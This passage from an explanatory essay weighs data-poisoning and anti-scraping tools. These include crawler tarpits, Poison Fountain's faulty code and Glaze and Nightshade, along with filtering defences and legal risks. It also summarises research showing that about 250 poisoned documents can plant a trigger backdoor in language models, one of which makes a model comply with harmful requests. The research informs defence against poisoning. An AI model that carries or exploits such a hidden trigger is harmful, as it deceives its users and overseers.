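A site owner can also leave the real pages unchanged and lead crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to separate pages made for them. A programmer known as Aaron built a trap of this kind, called Nepenthes, after Facebook's crawler hit his site more than 30 million times. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes it as an endless maze of pages with no links leading out. Aaron says crawlers can stay stuck in it for months and warns users that it is aggressive malware.

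Nepenthes can also feed the trapped crawler "Markov babble". A program generates the babble by counting which words follow which in a sample text, then choosing each new word at random from those that followed the previous one or two. The result looks natural in short phrases but has no overall meaning. Algorithmic Sabotage's *Trapping AI* (2025) offers a similar method against crawlers that ignore robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

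The makers of these traps want to make crawling more expensive as well as damage models. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) cites figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, showing that AI crawlers sent it more than 50 billion requests a day, nearly 1% of all the traffic it processed. According to the post, crawlers are likely to get better at hiding and at filtering out AI-generated trap pages, and traps are likely to become harder to recognise in response.

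Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to make AI models less accurate. Its makers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says the pages probably contain program code with logic errors that are hard to spot. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that they were inspired by research on how few malicious documents an attack needs.

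### What 250 documents can do

The best-known research of this kind comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until someone typed the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

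The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would be far harder for a large model.

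A second experiment taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

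Souly and colleagues designed their attack to stay hidden by leaving the model's other behaviour intact, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. Their result is therefore not evidence that 250 bad pages make a model worse in general. Poison Fountain's makers, by contrast, want a model to make more mistakes for everybody.

Planting a trigger probably takes far fewer documents than teaching a model a faulty way to sort a list. A trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document contradicts what the model learns about it. Examples of faulty sorting compete with every correct example the model has trained on, just as Nightshade's altered images compete with clean pictures of the concept they target.

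Even the hidden trigger might not survive in a finished product. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether triggers planted in early training would last through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Deduplication and quality filters

The researchers put the 250 documents straight into the training data, but developers normally filter web pages before training on them. If the filters removed 90% of the poisoned pages, an attacker would have to publish about 2,500 to get 250 through. Pages that end in hundreds of random tokens should be fairly easy to filter out.

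*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, curated its data. Marin started with 18.71 billion documents and removed 2.33 billion of them, about 12%, through deduplication, which deletes repeated copies. Deduplication is a good defence against someone who posts the same poisoned page on a thousand sites, because few copies will remain, but it is much less effective against a trap that generates a different page for every request.

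Marin then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to estimate how much text from each group would give the best results on standard tests. This could limit the harm from unrecognised poison. If Markov babble ends up in a low-quality group and makes the small models worse, the trainer will use less of that group. The method works less well for poison scattered thinly among good pages.

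Errors in well-written pages are the hardest to filter out. A page of faulty code can be tidy, well explained and original, so a filter that looks for garbled or repeated text won't remove it. A trainer could run the code against tests, but many code examples on the web don't include tests.

ShieldFont's text falls between babble and fluent errors. Its makers say that shielded text could pass publicly available filtering pipelines and enter a training set. dev.ua reports that strict filters removed more than 90% of shielded pages, and that about 20% of the content of those that passed was junk. As with Nightshade, removal suits an owner who only wants to keep their work out of a model, but not one who hopes to damage the model.

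The pages that do pass have little influence. ShieldFont's current release mainly replaces common English nouns, which a model learns from a huge number of correct examples. Marin's raw collection contained 25.25 trillion tokens, so a word that accounts for one token in 10,000 would occur about 2.5 billion times. If 1,000 shielded pages each misused that word ten times, there would be one misuse for every 250,000 correct uses.

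### Harm to readers and bystanders

ShieldFont gives the wrong words to any program that reads the HTML, whereas a perturbed picture still looks like the original to everyone. A search engine may list a page about a river under "engine", and Dobler (2026), in *ShieldFont*, includes lost visibility in search engines among the method's drawbacks. Copied text also contains the substitute words, so someone who quotes the page may unknowingly attribute a false statement to its author. Online translators also work from the false text.

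Blind readers are affected most directly, because screen readers speak the words in the file. ShieldFont's demonstration page hides the protected passage from screen readers and offers a button that uncovers the real text. People who use translators or choose their own font also have to press the button, which doesn't work if JavaScript is turned off. Anything that makes the text easier for a screen reader to reach, including this button, may also help a scraper.

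An earlier font, Amnesty's Mutant Font, had the same problem. It also disguised the stored text, and people discussed it in 2015 on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. One participant found that JAWS, a widely used screen reader, could not interpret the font, although text-recognition software could still read the text on screen. Singer, writing from an Apple address, pointed out that the font was just a substitution cipher and easy to crack.

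Crawler traps are easier to target, because an owner can list the maze in robots.txt so that search engines and other crawlers that respect the file never enter it. But once poisoned pages are in a public dataset, they affect people who had nothing to do with the crawling. Marin, for example, built its collection from 152 open datasets. If one of them contained Poison Fountain's faulty code, it could mislead the project and its users, even if a different organisation had ignored the site's rules.

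## Deciding whether to protect work before publishing it

An illustrator who has posted 150 pictures without protection and wants to post 50 more has three options. If she keeps the new pictures offline, she gives up what Shan and colleagues describe as an artist's main advertising. If she posts them as they are, anyone can train a model on them. She can also protect them before posting, and how much that helps depends on which use of her work she fears.

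### Choosing a tool

If an artist fears that someone will fine-tune a model to imitate her, Glaze is the tool to try. She has little legal protection, because copyright covers particular pictures and not an artistic style. According to the University of Cambridge, legal analysts noted that the animation company Studio Ghibli had few ways to respond when ChatGPT users made viral pictures in its style in 2025.

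An artist who fears that companies will train base models on her work needs Nightshade. Shan reports that Glaze and Mist did little better against base models than mislabelling pictures. But Nightshade works only if enough pictures are poisoned. Under its developers' 2% rule, 50 poisoned pictures are enough for a subject with about 2,500 related clean pictures. Someone who draws a rare breed of sheep might manage that alone, but someone who draws dogs could supply only a small share of the poisoned pictures needed. Shan suggests that owners coordinate. Disney, for example, could poison its own pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on a false meaning for "mermaid".

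If she fears that strangers will edit her pictures, protection is less likely to help her, because most of the strongest editors are now closed online services, which PhotoGuard isn't designed for.

### What the earlier pictures give away

Suppose she chooses Glaze. Once she posts the 50 new pictures, a quarter of her online work will be perturbed. Glaze still did well at that share in its original evaluation. An imitator who takes 20 of her 200 pictures at random has only about a 1 in 440 chance of getting no protected ones. But an imitator who sorts them by date can take all 20 from the old, unprotected pictures.

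Protecting new work is more useful to an artist whose style has changed. Half of the artists in the Glaze survey whose style had changed over their careers told Shan and his co-workers that they worried less about theft of their old styles. An illustrator who moved from pencil to watercolour last year gains more from protecting new work than one who has drawn the same cartoon characters for a decade.

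She can also replace the 150 old files with protected copies, which would take about three hours on a powerful graphics card at the speed of Glaze's first version. Replacing them only affects people who download the pictures afterwards. It makes sense to start with the pictures that come up first in a search for her name, because a casual imitator will probably take those. For copies on art sites she no longer uses, she has to rely on the sites' removal and opt-out options.

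### How strong to make the perturbation

An artist gains little by choosing a weaker setting than Glaze's usual one. Shan reports that lowering the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.03 raised the share of artists willing to post the protected picture by only about two percentage points. If she works in flat colours, she may still want to check how skies, skin and plain backgrounds look before posting.

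Some artists post low-resolution copies instead. This may deter someone who wants to print the picture, but it does little to stop an imitator, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 trains on pictures of only 512 by 512 pixels.

### What a platform's processing leaves

Most illustrators post on social media, where the platform changes the file again. Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025), in *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, cite earlier measurements showing that nine out of ten platforms compress pictures as JPEGs and that Facebook shrinks any picture larger than 2,048 pixels. They tested how well Glaze 2.1 withstands such changes.

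The researchers took 20 pictures by each of four historical artists (Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha) and applied Glaze at its highest strength. For each artist, they used DreamBooth to fine-tune five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one on the unprotected pictures, one on the protected pictures, and three on protected pictures after different kinds of simulated processing: JPEG compression at 80% quality (a level chosen after test uploads to Instagram), reduction from 1,080 to 512 pixels a side, and a blur followed by sharpening.

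Ninety people, recruited online without regard to their knowledge of art, studied nine original works by each artist. They then looked at 15 generated pictures per artist, three from each model, and selected all that they felt best represented the artist's style. The table's last column gives the share of Glaze's effect that the processing undid. For example, Glaze lowered the selection rate by 30.9 percentage points, and JPEG compression restored 19 of those points, or 61%.

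| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Imitations selected | Share of Glaze's effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 57.4% | – |
| Glaze 2.1 | 26.5% | – |
| Glaze, then blurred and sharpened | 38.2% | 38% |
| Glaze, then reduced in size | 42.8% | 53% |
| Glaze, then JPEG compression | 45.5% | 61% |

These results conflict with the Glaze Project's claim that resizing and compression do not break Glaze. In its developers' test, artists rated the protection successful at least 87.4% of the time even after JPEG compression. But the compression was heavy enough to spoil the pictures, and a bad-looking imitation counted as a success for Glaze. Milder compression, such as the kind platforms apply, can weaken the perturbation and still leave an imitator with good pictures to train on.

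The new study has weaknesses. All four artists are historical, so the base model may already have known their styles. Each percentage for a single artist depends on only three generated pictures. This small sample may explain the odd result that people selected 68.5% of the Van Gogh imitations made from compressed Glaze pictures but only 54.4% of those made from unprotected ones. When a model's output was uneven, Nasyrov and colleagues generated up to 25 pictures per prompt and chose the best three by hand. A real imitator would do the same, but choosing by hand makes the results depend on the researchers' taste.

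The figure for JPEG compression may also include some of the effect of resizing. The researchers set those pictures to 1,080 pixels a side before compressing them, then apparently shrank them to 512 for training. Shrinking alone undid 53% of Glaze's effect, so compression may have added little.

An illustrator can avoid one round of resizing by shrinking her picture to the platform's display size before she runs Glaze, but she can't stop an imitator from shrinking it further. If she has a suitable graphics card, she can also download the posted images and fine-tune a model on them to see how much of the protection survives.

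### Whether weak protection does harm

Hönig and colleagues worry that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish more. The Glaze Project replies that its critics underestimate artists' resilience.

This is partly a question about behaviour, and neither side offers evidence to answer it, such as a comparison of what artists posted before and after they began using Glaze. The developers say they have repeatedly explained the limits on their website, on social media and in emails. Scientific American reports that the artist Zakuga found some comfort in Glaze and Nightshade, while experts warned that such tools are no long-term solution. That comfort could be harmless, but if it changes what she posts, it could be what the critics fear.

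Our illustrator can avoid most of this risk by assuming the protection will fail when she decides which pictures to post. If she would post all 50 anyway, using Glaze takes some time and may leave visible marks, but it may stop a casual imitator. She should keep offline any picture she would post only because Glaze protects it, since she can't take back the copies later.

### The case for deterrence

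The argument for using Nightshade is that it could deter companies from scraping pictures without consent, whether or not it protects any particular picture. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told the student newspaper Chicago Maroon that Glaze is a defence and Nightshade an "offensive deterrent". The developers say in a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) that they aim to put "a small incremental price" on each picture that a company takes without permission. If the total price is high enough, buying licences becomes cheaper than scraping.

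But a company will pay no more for licences than its cheapest workaround costs. Suppose it can screen pictures for a hundredth of a cent each. Screening 600 million pictures would then cost $60,000, while licensing them at a dollar each would cost $600 million. If screening works as well as LightShed's results suggest, the company has little reason to buy licences until there are too many protected pictures to drop. Zhao told Axios, in *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), that he expected a "cat and mouse" game with AI developers.

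Other critics doubt that the poison works at all outside the laboratory. Sam (2024), in *Why those "training data poisoning" gimmicks don't really work*, argues that each model learns its own quirks from its training data. A perturbation that people can't see exploits those quirks, so it is "overwhelmingly likely not to work on any other model". Sam offers no experiment, and Nightshade transferred between the four models its developers tested, which is evidence against such a strong claim. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, since several older protections against fine-tuning failed on SDXL.

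### Evidence that trainers have changed their behaviour

By mid-2025, Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads, the University of Cambridge reports. According to Shan, people had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release, and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, later put Glaze's total at 3.75 million. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao says Glaze reached five million downloads after 21 months, and the article gives a newer figure of almost seven million.

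These numbers are weak evidence about deterrence. If the last two counts are from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for only around two million of the nine million downloads, and Glaze isn't meant to affect base models. Downloads also don't measure use well, because an artist who installs each new version of Glaze may count five times, and someone who deletes it after one try counts as much as someone who protects every picture. Nor do download counts show how many poisoned pictures are online, which a company deciding whether to scrape would want to know.

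There is much less evidence that AI companies have changed their behaviour. Nightshade's developers told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the risk before publishing their work. After the Studio Ghibli pictures, OpenAI said it would block some requests for pictures in living artists' styles. This shows that a company can respond to public pressure, but the University of Cambridge account links the change to the discussion of those pictures, not to poisoned data.

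Zhao was cautious when Nightshade was new, saying that companies had "very little incentive" to change and that "we'll see if it actually happens", according to Smithsonian Magazine. In his 2025 dissertation, Shan lists the tools' influence as millions of downloads, use by creative platforms, and mentions in policy discussions and court cases. The list includes no company that began buying licences because of Nightshade and no commercial model damaged by it. Zhao warned in the University of Chicago Magazine that a model becomes useless once 500 prompts are poisoned. This matches the laboratory experiments, but he gives no example from a commercial product.

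The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no damage has occurred. A company that found poison in a new model could go back to an older version and tell nobody. It might also mistake the effect of a few poisoned pictures for an ordinary fault.

Better evidence could come from internal documents released in a lawsuit, which might show that a company dropped a source because it feared poisoned data. Website logs could show whether sites that advertise Nightshade get fewer crawler visits than similar sites that don't. A large group of artists could agree on one rare subject and one false meaning, poison their pictures, and check whether new models get that subject wrong more often than comparable subjects. For now, deterrence is a plausible aim, but no one has shown that poisoning has deterred any company.

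### Opt-outs and reserved rights

The illustrator can also ask AI trainers not to collect her work. On her own website, she can do this with robots.txt, which is free, doesn't alter her pictures and works immediately on crawlers that respect it. But only a site's operator can set its robots.txt, so she can't use it for her pictures on Instagram or for copies that other people have posted.

Shan notes that following these instructions is voluntary. Large companies have promised to follow them, small ones have little reason to, and owners have no reliable way to detect violations. He cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, whose title says that scrapers "selectively respect" robots.txt.

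Platform settings, where available, can cover pictures on sites the illustrator doesn't control. They may restrict outside crawlers, the platform's own training, or both, so she needs to check which. Shan notes that some platforms have changed their terms to claim the right to train on what users post. In that case, the company displaying her picture is also the one training on it, and it may have the original upload from before any compression.

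European law gives an opt-out more force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For online work, the owner should do this in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the act commit to following robots.txt.

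Owners can't opt out of the separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural institutions. The directive doesn't list the accepted formats for an opt-out, so the illustrator is safest using more than one, such as robots.txt, a notice in the file's metadata and a statement on the page. A Nightshade perturbation is a poor substitute because it doesn't expressly reserve any rights. A reservation added today does little about the 150 pictures that trainers may already have copied.

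The United States has no equivalent statutory opt-out. Whether a company needs permission to train depends largely on fair use, which courts are applying case by case. Shan cites a 2025 ruling in Meta's favour in a case brought by authors.

| Option | Pictures it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Those on her own site | Crawlers can ignore it |
| Platform settings | Those on that platform | The platform sets the terms and may train on the pictures itself |
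| Reservation under EU law | Those available online, if the notice is machine-readable | No opt-out from the research exception, and violations are hard to detect |
| Glaze or Nightshade | Any file she can alter before posting | Removal, detection and later models |

She can use all four together. An opt-out is most useful against a company with a legal department, and Glaze is most useful against an individual who would never read the opt-out notice.

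### Whether removing a perturbation is illegal

In an interview for *Meet Nightshade* (Keegan, 2023), Shan compared Nightshade to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and e-books. Special laws forbid people to break those locks, even in some cases where doing so doesn't infringe copyright. No court appears to have decided whether such laws also cover Glaze or Nightshade.

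In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Perturbing a picture on an open web page probably doesn't count as such a measure, because anyone can still view and download the picture without a key or password. The act also bans selling tools for circumventing measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. But Glaze doesn't prevent copying, and it is disputed whether training on the copies infringes any right.

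The EU's rules leave more room for argument. The 2001 copyright directive covers technology designed to prevent or restrict acts the owner hasn't authorised, and its examples include encryption, scrambling or "other transformation of the work". An owner could argue that a perturbation is such a transformation, meant to restrict unauthorised training. A trainer could reply that the perturbation doesn't control the use of the picture, and that ordinary resizing and compression already weaken it. It would be especially hard to treat a platform's routine compression as unlawful circumvention.

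Ordinary copyright still applies to a picture treated with Glaze. Someone who strips Glaze from the picture makes a copy, which may infringe copyright if no exception or fair-use defence applies. Whether someone may imitate the artist's style is a separate question.

### Whether publishing poisoned work is risky

The illustrator may also wonder whether a company could sue her for damaging its model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids knowingly transmitting code or information and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A company might argue that posting a Nightshade picture violates the Act. She could reply that she posted her own picture on her own page, and that the company chose to copy it and train on it, perhaps against her instructions. No court appears to have settled this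 question either.

When Axios asked Zhao about people who might poison models to make them offensive, he said developers "are responsible for what their models produce." That is his opinion, not a rule of law, and it would be less convincing if someone poisoned pictures to make a model produce racist images.

Intent and circumstances would probably affect the legal risk. Glaze carries less risk than Nightshade because it is meant to stop a model from copying one artist, while Nightshade is meant to make the model give false results to all of its users. The risk is clearest when an illustrator licenses pictures to a company for training and secretly delivers poisoned files. The company could then have an ordinary claim for breach of contract and would not need a new theory of computer damage.
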